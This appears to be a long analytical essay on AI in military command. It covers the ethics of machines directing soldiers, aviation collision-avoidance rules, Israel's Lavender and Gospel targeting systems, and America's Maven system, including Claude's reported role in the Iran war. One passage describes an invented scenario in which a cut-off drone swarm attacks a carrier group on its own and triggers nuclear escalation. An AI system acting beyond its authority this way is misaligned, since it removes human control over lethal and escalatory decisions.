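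### The problems Sparrow and Henschke raise themselves

In the second half of their paper, Sparrow and Henschke discuss what is wrong with minotaurs. They worry first that machines will not care about the people they command, so an AI general might sacrifice infantry to clear the way for a more valuable robot. They separate the fear that a machine will waste lives, which a good record in battle could settle, from the objection that machines should not make decisions about human lives at all.

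They give two philosophical versions of that objection. Immanuel Kant held that people must always treat one another as ends and never merely as means, and it is hard to see how a machine could show a soldier that respect. The republican tradition in political philosophy holds that people are unfree when they live under someone's arbitrary power, even if that person treats them kindly. A machine's power looks arbitrary because a machine cannot take part in giving and answering reasons.

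Sparrow and Henschke find merit in both but doubt that either applies only to machines. Soldiers agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and human officers already send them to die for reasons they may never hear. The two philosophers still feel that something is wrong with letting a machine do this. Putting people under a machine's command seems to express the idea that machines matter more than people, or are at least better. They leave this as an intuition that needs clarifying, but note that if it is wrong for a machine to tell people what to do, it is hard to see how it could be acceptable for an autonomous weapon to kill them.

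The reply about human officers is too hasty. A lieutenant who orders an assault can hear a sergeant's objection, change the plan, and often has to join the assault. Current language models can give reasons and respond to objections, which weakens the claim that machines cannot take part in such an exchange at all. But the lieutenant also has something to lose, and a soldier might reasonably count that as part of being treated with respect.

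In the podcast, Sparrow also raised the more practical worry that human generals who leave the fighting to machines may lose the skill to take over again if the enemy's machines prove better. He asked who would enlist to be "fodder for the machines". He also insisted that no country should start a war on a machine's decision. In a later episode, the US Army War College's *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, his colleague Henschke said he expects civilians to distrust an invading force if they believe AI makes its strategic decisions, even if the force obeys the law and has come to help.

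### Pilots who must follow a machine

Civil aviation already requires people to obey a machine over another person. Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, known as TCAS or ACAS, that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each one will pass closest. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes the system's two kinds of warning. At high altitude, the crew gets a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before the closest point, telling them to look for the other aircraft, and a resolution advisory at 35 seconds, telling them to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry the system, their computers coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. The designers assumed that pilots would respond within five seconds and without asking air traffic control.

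On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for them was working alone at two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach him. The Swiss controller noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb, while the Boeing's system instructed its crew to descend.

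The Russian copilot pointed out that the system was instructing them to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, then misstated the direction the other aircraft was coming from. The Boeing's crew followed their own system's instruction to descend, so both jets descended. They collided 36 seconds after the systems issued their instructions, and all 71 people aboard the two jets died.

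Both crews had followed their training. The Russian aircraft's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important tool and the collision-avoidance system as an additional one, while the cargo airline's manual put the system first. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Yaizu, Japan, in 2001, when a controller confused two flight numbers. In August 2002 ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, wrote to governments about the importance of following the system's resolution advisories, partly because a controller may not know that it has issued one. The international rules later changed and now tell pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety library. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* dates the change to November 2003.

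The British version of the rule, set out in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires an immediate response unless following the advisory "would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft". The exception is narrow, and EASA, the European regulator, has warned that some crews wrongly thought they could ignore an advisory because they could see the other aircraft. The system's authority is also limited. Eurocontrol's *ACAS II Bulletin* reminds pilots that they must not manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone, and must keep obeying the controller until a resolution advisory arrives. The system is therefore only an adviser when it issues a traffic advisory at 48 seconds, and takes priority over the controller when it issues a resolution advisory at 35 seconds.

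### Whether the aviation rule would work in a headquarters

The aviation rule is good evidence that people can rightly bind themselves to follow a machine. Several conditions make it reasonable.

A collision-avoidance system only has to keep two aircraft apart, which it does by telling pilots to climb or descend. Someone who approves targets or directs a brigade has to weigh the mission against the danger to soldiers and civilians, and people disagree about how to do that. Software can rank the options only after someone has decided how much weight to give each of these concerns.

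Regulators can also test the system's performance, since it is clear whether two aircraft kept a safe distance, and airlines fly enough hours to expose faults. Operational trials in several countries led to a revised version in 1993. That version could not reverse an instruction in situations like the one over Yaizu, and engineers later produced one that could. A headquarters has no comparable record, because battles are rarer and their results are harder to check.

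People made the rule, published it and can withdraw it. An army could meet this condition if a commander ordered a unit to follow a particular message from a particular system, as with the rocket battery's pre-approved fire missions. But when a staff simply gets used to accepting recommendations, nobody has decided that the software should bind them, so nobody sets limits or writes exceptions.

Aviation also depends on cooperation. Both crews want to avoid a collision, and both aircraft transmit their true altitude. An enemy has a strong reason to send false signals and will study the system to find what it fails to detect. A rule that soldiers must obey the machine immediately would then let anyone who fooled the machine control the soldiers.

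The best candidate for a military AI order that soldiers must follow is probably a warning against friendly fire. A system could track the radios of friendly units and tell a gun crew to hold fire when one of them is in the target area. The task is narrow, the tracked units are cooperating, and an army could test the system in exercises. A commander might reasonably make the warning binding, except for a crew under direct attack. This would address Sparrow and Henschke's most persuasive moral concern without letting the machine choose targets. The system could still fail, since a radio may be broken or in enemy hands, and a crew that wrongly holds fire may leave other soldiers unprotected.

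Most headquarters work is less like the aviation case. A resolution advisory lasts for seconds and is meant to save everyone aboard both aircraft, whereas an order to attack may last for days, and whoever gives it accepts that some of the people who carry it out will die.

### Johnson's "AI commander" problem

In *The AI Commander Problem* (2023), James Johnson, a scholar of military AI at the University of Aberdeen, worries that AI will take on the role of commander without anyone having argued that it should. In an essay for the European Leadership Network, he argues that automating the cycle of observing, deciding and acting would make AI a strategic actor in its own right, by design or by accident. He says machines cannot reliably assist human decisions in command and control, let alone replace them.

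He illustrates this with an invented war over Taiwan in 2027. A swarm of Chinese drones, low on power and out of contact with its controllers, receives a warning about an American carrier group and decides to attack, without accounting for how the conflict might escalate. The United States responds by bombing a Chinese naval base. China fears for its nuclear submarines, strikes American bases in Japan and Guam, and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the ocean near Hawaii. Each government thinks its own move is limited, but neither can read the other's signals.

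The story is about machines commanding machines, so it is only indirectly relevant to minotaurs. A human crew that received the same instruction could have hesitated or asked for confirmation, which is a reason to keep people in the team even when software directs it. Defenders of AI direction can also point out that human officers out of contact with their headquarters have caused crises too. Johnson recommends extensive testing, restricting the decisions AI may make, clear protocols for different situations, and research on fail-safes. An army could adopt all of these and still let software direct limited tasks, such as running a supply convoy.

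Those remedies work less well against the gradual change that Johnson and Sparrow both fear. A rule can stop a program from authorising a strike, but it cannot stop a tired officer from approving whatever the program suggests. Johnson (2026), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, therefore pays more attention to the people using the system. He proposes mandatory override mechanisms, which help only if officers use them, along with training for particular situations and ways of adjusting how far users trust a system. Sparrow makes a similar point in the later podcast. Airlines require pilots to obey one kind of warning, but he credits them with also training people to consider that their instruments may be wrong and to keep the skills they would need without them.

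### Command in situations without precedent

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, object that command requires abductive reasoning, which they say generative AI lacks by design. They describe abductive reasoning as drawing inferences about a problem that nobody has met before, whereas inductive reasoning predicts from past cases. They report that the historian Lawrence Freedman studied command decisions from the Korean War onwards and found no meaningful pattern in them. If there is no pattern, a system that works by finding patterns cannot learn from those decisions.

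Wilcox and Metcalf draw partly on war games held at the US Army War College in July 2025, which used a tool built on GPT-4o. They call this evidence anecdotal and concede that the technology has already advanced. The claim about design now looks too strong. The leading models of autumn 2026 can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles by experiment and have produced new mathematical proofs, neither of which they could do by repeating an answer from their training data. If past decisions show no pattern, as Freedman found, a general's long experience is also a less certain guide.

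Success at puzzles and proofs does not show that a model could command in war. Someone solving a puzzle learns fairly quickly whether a move has worked, and another mathematician or a program can check a proof. A commander may wait weeks to learn whether an attack achieved anything, while the enemy tries to make it look like a success. Wilcox and Metcalf could more safely claim that nobody has yet shown these systems to be reliable in such conditions. That is a reason to withhold authority for now, though better evidence could remove that reason.

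Wilcox and Metcalf's argument from mission command depends less on what the models can do. Mission command leaves the method to subordinates, which requires trust, a shared understanding of the situation and the willingness to act without instructions. Wilcox and Metcalf think good commanders also have an emotional bond with their troops, which helps them judge what a tired battalion can still do. They want staff officers to "own" a problem, treating it as though the outcome will affect them personally, because the officer is the one who must brief the plan and live with the consequences. They also want officers who no longer understand a plan to work without the software until they do.

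A defender of minotaurs could answer that an AI system might practise mission command itself, giving a platoon a purpose and leaving the method to its lieutenant. It might even do this better than a general who interferes by video link. But the platoon would still need to decide what to do when the purpose no longer made sense, which takes practice. Soldiers who have spent years following detailed prompts, like warehouse workers with handheld devices, may be out of practice when the signal drops.

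### Responsibility for the lives at stake

The last objection is that a machine cannot answer for the people it sends into danger. Sparrow raises it in the later podcast, although he helped to write the case for minotaurs. He says computers will not feel regret, will not stand trial for war crimes and cannot explain to a grieving relative why a son has come home in a body bag. He is willing to let machines carry out morally difficult decisions but wants people to make them, and he thinks "Win this war" is the wrong level of command to hand over.

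In their paper, he and Henschke suspect that the law will assign responsibility to a person further up the chain of command. Existing law does much the same, as the clinic example showed. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives a moral basis for this. Commanders have always answered for things they did not personally do. A US Navy captain who is asleep when her crew's negligence causes a collision still loses her command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her. Similarly, Filler argues, a commander can exercise judgment beforehand by setting the limits within which a system may act. If the system stays within those limits, the commander is still responsible for what it does, having delegated only the execution.

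Filler argues that commanders have earned the right to delegate lethal action to a system only if they can explain when and why it is reliable. If they accept its output as binding because it is fast or technically validated, they have surrendered their responsibility, and the software becomes what he calls a "moral car wash". But he thinks commanders are also responsible for the consequences of refusing AI. A commander who rejects a tool that would have spared civilians, because the older method feels morally safer, has accepted avoidable harm.

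Pilots must follow a collision-avoidance system's resolution advisory without questioning it, which seems to break Filler's rule. Yet the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* leaves the pilot in command responsible for avoiding a collision, even when acting on the system's instructions. Pilots can both obey and remain responsible because engineers and regulators questioned the system in advance, over many years, so the pilot has only to recognise the rare case in which obeying would endanger the aircraft. A commander using a new targeting system could not yet rely on such scrutiny.

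Holding a person further up the chain of command responsible gives a court someone to try, but it only partly answers the bereaved parents whom Sparrow and Henschke imagine. A company commander who ordered an attack on a hill can tell them why the hill mattered and why their son's platoon had to take it. An officer who approved an AI system months earlier may never have heard of the hill. That officer can explain why the system seemed trustworthy, and perhaps read out the reasons it recorded, but did not decide that the hill was worth risking their son's life.

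## Lavender, the Israeli system that listed people as targets

Sparrow and Henschke predicted that soldiers would come to obey machines that had no formal authority over them. Some Israeli intelligence officers say this happened in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, draws on interviews with six of these officers, who remained anonymous. They described a program called Lavender that listed tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, whom the air force could then bomb at home.

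According to Abraham, once Lavender had classified someone as a Hamas militant, officers were "essentially asked to treat that as an order". They did not have to check why the program chose that person or examine the raw intelligence. He also writes that the army treated the program's output "as if it were a human decision", a phrase he quotes from his sources, while "order" is his own summary of what they told him. The two descriptions differ, because an officer may question a colleague's decision but must obey a lawful order.

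### How a name reached the list

The military trained Lavender on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program then searched for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A person's score could rise if, for example, they belonged to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas's own files, according to the Washington Post investigation *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024).

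A score made someone a target only if it was above a threshold that people set. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that when they ran out of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold because their superiors were shouting for more. He said the list peaked at 37,000 people. It grew and shrank with the definition of a Hamas operative, which at its broadest included police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Much of the list therefore depended on choices people had made before the program scored anyone.

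### From a name to a strike

Before the war, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against each one and find out where he lived and when he was home. After 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank, and its officers could not do this for tens of thousands of people. Intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. About two weeks into the war, the army approved general use of the lists. Abraham's sources described the following steps for suspected junior militants.

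| Step | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Rated almost everyone in Gaza | Chose the training data |
| Listing | Listed everyone above the threshold | Set the threshold |
| Checking the name | Nothing | Confirmed that the target was a man |
| Tracking | Alerted an officer when the target came home | Added names to the tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?" |
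| Estimating civilian deaths | Calculated how many civilians were in the house | Compared the number with a fixed limit |
| Striking | Nothing | Marked the house and bombed it |

The check on each name was whether the target was a man. The two groups' military wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, often just listening to a voice, and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could not catch a man whose father or brother had given him a militant's phone, and B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind. He still defended the program, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

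The 20-second check covered only the target's identity. Officers still had to consider civilian deaths, but two sources said the army had set a general limit of 15 or 20 for each junior militant instead of weighing each case. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, fell to five, and later rose again.

The Washington Post describes how crude the estimates could be. For a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, one soldier's unit had to estimate the number of people in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby mast, then divide it by the number who normally lived there. A result of 25 per cent or less turned a building green on the screen, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb it. In a district of 1,000 people, 200 connected phones would give 20 per cent, which would show as green. If the phones' owners had 100 children without phones with them, the true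 figure would be 30 per cent, but the commander would still see green.

### Gospel and the target bank

Lavender listed people, while a related system called Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings and other sites. Gospel searched intercepted messages, satellite images and social media for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst vetted its recommendations, and a senior officer entered those that passed into the "target bank", a store of locations ready to be attacked. The Post reports that Lavender's scores also fed into Gospel.

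Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before Gospel, and that Gospel produced 100 a day. That rate is about 730 times higher, but it doesn't measure how many of the targets were correct. By 2 November 2023, the military was crediting Gospel with helping it bomb 12,000 targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claim that the system also reduced civilian casualties, which critics considered unproven.

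Before the war, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. Former officials told the Post that intelligence reports did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human analyst's. A junior analyst could click through to the evidence behind a prediction, but a general reading the report might not know that it contained a prediction to question.

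### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejected Abraham's account on the day he published it. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people the military could attack (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). It also told +972 that its tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that every target is legitimate.

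The description of Lavender as merely a database is hard to reconcile with what one of the military's officers had said. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, but that people made the final decisions. Three people familiar with Lavender also told the Post about its scores.

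The denial is more convincing about what the rules required than about whether officers followed them. Abraham's sources do not claim that aircraft bombed houses without human approval, and an Israeli intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. The two sides disagree about what that officer had to check before signing. A written requirement for independent verification could have existed throughout the war, even if commanders relaxed it or officers ignored it.

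The Guardian published a similar account on the same day, but The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* notes that it relied on the same sources, so it did not independently confirm the claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

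Abraham's sources also differed on timing. A source he calls E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, the bombing ended around the time the army gave general approval to the lists. Another source said the army added everyone on Lavender's list to the tracking programs only a few weeks later, when ground forces entered Gaza. Both might be right about their own units, but it is unclear how many people the air force bombed under the 20-second procedure.

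### Whether reviews lasted only seconds

Dwoskin's investigation, published in December 2024, describes more varied practices. Many analysts had to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender, and the vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Two people told The Washington Post that the military had originally required two pieces of human intelligence to support a prediction from Lavender, and reduced this to one at the start of the war.

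But some of the Post's sources described weaker checks. One soldier said poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which matches what B. told Abraham. Both journalists kept their sources anonymous, so some of the same people may have spoken to both.

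Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), citing Dwoskin, call the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect" in *What is Human in Judgment?*, their study of how West Point cadets use machine advice. They say the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

Dwoskin's reporting supports them in part. Twenty seconds was not the standard for every target, but her sources also describe cases with hardly any check. The claim about commanders' confidence levels is compatible with Abraham's reporting, because commanders can accept a certain level of confidence and also let officers approve names in seconds. His sources said that officers moved the threshold, and that the longer check was dropped because commanders had accepted a 10 per cent error rate.

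In more recent research, the sociologist Ori Schwarz found that the military had to overcome resistance to these systems among its own intelligence staff. Reserve officers told him that analysts often abandoned programs whose scores they could not explain. One developer won them over by showing that "Sharon", a respected analyst, had already reviewed a target. When analysts thought that only a model had produced a target, they started again from scratch. Schwarz also cites a case in which officers noticed that software had mistaken a list of school pupils taking an exam for a list of possible militants, an error that could have put about 1,000 teenagers at risk. These accounts concern several systems and do not show how carefully officers treated Lavender's names, but they make it unlikely that every analyst simply approved whatever the software produced.

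### The arithmetic of a 10 per cent error rate

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on the list at its peak did not belong to an armed group, 3,700 people were listed by mistake. This estimate assumes that the sample was typical of the whole list, that the people who checked it were right, and that the error rate stayed the same as the list changed.

Abraham gives the sample's size only as several hundred names. If it was 300, the true error rate could plausibly have been between about 7 and 13 per cent, which would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes.

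Lowering the threshold would probably have raised the error rate, because it added people who looked less like known militants. As an invented example, suppose the list had 20,000 names when staff checked it, and 2,000 (10 per cent) were wrong. If a lower threshold then added 17,000 names and 30 per cent of those were wrong, the full list would contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19 per cent. A check at one threshold therefore cannot justify using the list at another.

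The data could also mislead the analysts who checked Lavender's output. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. If a phone record wrongly linked a man to Hamas, an analyst who checked his name against the same record would have marked Lavender's mistake as correct.

Even 3,700 mistakes would be about 0.16 per cent of Gaza's population. A program can therefore classify almost every civilian in a territory correctly and still list thousands as militants. The 3,700 figure is not an estimate of deaths, because not everyone on the list was bombed.

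The error rate also leaves out most of the civilians at risk. In 100 strikes, a 10 per cent error rate would mean ten misidentified men, while a limit of 15 civilians per strike would permit up to 1,500 other civilian deaths. Schwarz argues that such systems could have helped to legitimise mass killing even without errors, because they gave the military a separate justification for each of thousands of targets.

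Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the short checks than it seems. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's targeting centre around the clock early in the war. If each had worked 12 hours a day on nothing else, they could have given every name half an hour in just over five days. They also had to vet Gospel's recommendations, so it would have taken longer, but commanders could still have chosen slower, more careful checks.

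### Who gave the order

In law, a program cannot issue an order, so if Abraham's account is true, the orders came from people. Commanders decided that junior militants could be targeted, approved the use of Lavender's lists, dropped the requirement to examine the intelligence and set how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill. The army told its officers to "treat that as an order". That instruction resembles the standing order to fire on a system's missions in the earlier rocket battery example, except that an officer still had to approve each name.

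Responsibility would be spread among many people. One of Abraham's sources said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision, and said senior officers did not make such decisions. A commander who had approved the lists in general might never have learned of the additions.

Responsibility also depends on whether commanders waived the check or officers skipped it. If commanders told officers that confirming the target's sex was enough, the commanders are responsible for that rule. If the rules still required an independent examination, as the military says, an officer who approved a name after 20 seconds broke them. Commanders would then have to answer for it if they knew and let it continue. The Post's reporting suggests that both happened, since the military halved the required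 corroboration and some poorly trained soldiers used none.

Calling the machine the decision-maker does capture something that the legal answer misses, which is that everyone involved can act on human orders without any of them deciding that a particular man is a militant. Suppose a man takes over his brother's old phone and Lavender gives him a score of 82. Targets are running short, so an officer lowers the threshold from 85 to 80. Another officer hears a male voice on the phone and approves the name, and a pilot receives the location of the house. The first officer made the man a target without ever seeing his name, the second knew only that he was male, and the pilot may have known only where to drop the bomb.

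According to one of Schwarz's interviewees, a senior officer proposed removing the approving officer and sending the highest-scoring targets straight to the aircraft. The military rejected the idea, and another officer said it had deliberately kept a person in the loop so that there would be no "mistakes without owners". Keeping an approving officer gives a court or an inquiry someone to question. But if he had 20 seconds and was checking only for a man's voice, he could be held responsible for a mistake he had no real chance to prevent.

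## The Maven Smart System in American headquarters

The American military's Maven Smart System covers far more of the targeting process than Lavender did. It puts it all on one screen, from the first satellite image to the damage assessment. The system came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor.

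Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the programme, told Tech Policy Press that every US combatant command now uses the system. These commands are the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as space. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users. The estimate starts from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and depends on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

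### From a satellite image to a strike

Suppose a satellite photographs a mobile missile launcher. A computer-vision program, trained to recognise objects in pictures, draws a yellow box around the launcher on an analyst's screen. The analyst must decide whether the box contains a launcher or something else, such as a fuel lorry. Without the program, the analyst might never have opened the picture. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one person would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites. The program therefore largely determines which images people look at, and if it misses the launcher, probably nobody will see it.

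Maven then shows the launcher on a shared map alongside information from other sources. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 sources to the system in 2024, according to Manson's book. The map might show a radio intercept from the same street and a friendly patrol two kilometres away, and an analyst would have to judge whether the intercept came from the launcher's crew. Before Maven, analysts collected this information from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, says they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

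If the launcher seems worth attacking, an analyst nominates it as a target. Software can rank it against other nominations, but the targeting staff must confirm that it is a lawful target and not on the no-strike list, which covers places such as schools. A military lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of a strike.

The staff must also match the target to a weapon. An algorithm proposes aircraft or launchers and ranks them. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares these options by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer picks one and has to consider what those measures leave out, such as whether anyone is working in a targeted warehouse.

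Maven sends the request up the chain of command, where someone with the authority to order the strike must approve it. The firing unit can then receive the target digitally. The U.S. Department of War describes an exercise in which a rocket artillery unit received targeting data through Maven while it practised loading a launcher onto a transport aircraft. A user can select a target, choose a weapon and order the strike without leaving the system, according to CSIS, but having an account does not give the user the authority to order a strike.

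After the strike, new drone or satellite pictures appear in Maven. An analyst judges whether the rocket destroyed the launcher, and the commander decides whether to attack again.

Most targets in a planned air campaign reach the system by a slower route. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes this process, drawing on an account by The Economist's Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets. Other staff match these to weapons, a lawyer advises, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for individual units. None of this requires anyone to spot a target in a new photograph. A building can stay in the database for years, and if its entry is wrong, every later step relies on the error.

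### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice and has tested the system since 2020 in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The earlier cell dealt with targets that had to be hit quickly and is widely considered the most efficient in American military history.

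Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The study is mainly about how the Army and its contractors built the system, and the comparison takes up only a few sentences. Probasco does not define "performance". It could be the number of targets per day, the time from detection to firing or the share of strikes that hit the right target, and a cell could match its predecessor on one of these while doing worse on another. It is also unclear whether the two headcounts cover the same jobs. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers in the exercises, and someone outside the cell had to maintain the algorithms and data feeds.

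The Iraq cell was also fighting a war, whereas the corps was firing at practice targets, where a wrong identification kills nobody and the organisers know the right answer. The comparison is good evidence that Maven saves a great deal of labour, but it doesn't measure mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite the study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but Probasco describes a hundredfold difference in the number of people.

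The study also contains some evidence that soldiers do not simply accept what the software suggests. Some noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. They could do this because they had a way of noticing mistakes and, in an exercise, had developers nearby and were not under enemy fire.

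Army leaders hoped that the system would eventually let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. A commander making them all would have 3.6 seconds for each, while the 20 members of the cell, sharing them equally and doing nothing else, would have 72 seconds for each. In 2024 General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps said that the corps could pass a target digitally in under a minute, according to C4ISRNET. We can infer little from that speed about how long anyone spends considering the target, since it measures only how fast the information moves.

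General Michael Kurilla, who started this work as corps commander, later took charge of Central Command. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that he introduced similar methods there, including parts of Maven. Central Command therefore had some years of practice with the system before using it in a large war.

### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Pentagon officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). They also say it processes about six million pages of text a day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in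 the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

These totals do not show how much Maven contributed, because a force with more aircraft and missiles would have hit more targets with any software. Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor at Central Command, described the opening attack as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

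The evidence on time saved is more direct, though it comes from the military itself. Cooper said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take his planners hours or days. Officials involved in a later Pentagon investigation said that staff in earlier wars had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, including checking how each one served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they said, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

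Manson's book contains an even larger claim. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, quotes an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon. The official said that large language models had made targeting five times faster and allowed the United States to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day. American forces hit about a fifth of that number on the first day in Iran, so the war did not demonstrate that capacity.

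The official accounts of how Central Command works do not say which officers approved the targets for the strikes or how long they spent on each. Defense One says Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets, which goes further than Directive 3000.09 but fits those accounts. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long each approval took, because several officers may have shared the work and staff had prepared many of the targets before the war began.

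### What the language model did, and on what terms

The language model in Maven was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Palantir had announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, where few other models were available. Users of Palantir's software can ask questions in ordinary language, search documents and build assistants for particular tasks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can also find patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts develop courses of action.

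Reports disagree about Claude's part in choosing targets. The Washington Post, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps to coordinate Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. It adds that Maven was combining data and assessing damage before language models existed.

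Both accounts could accurately describe the same screen. An analyst might ask Claude which coastal missile sites matter most and receive a ranked list compiled by other programs. Claude would not have found the sites, but its summary might determine which ones the analyst examined first. Anyone checking the list would need to know which program produced each part.

Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked the company to drop these restrictions and accept "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which requires Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The Cove dates the government's break with Anthropic to 27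 February, the day before the bombing started, so American forces were using Claude when the war began even though the government was trying to remove it.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court. A federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction in March, but an appeals court in Washington denied the company's emergency request in April. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS found it unclear which of these models, if any, would become available in Maven.

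The dispute had little bearing on whether officers were really making the decisions. A rule against fully autonomous weapons permits a model to rank hundreds of targets as long as a person approves each strike. It does not set a minimum review time or specify what that person must check. Replacing Claude with another company's model would not add these requirements.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has investigated but not published its report, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in the Los Angeles Times.

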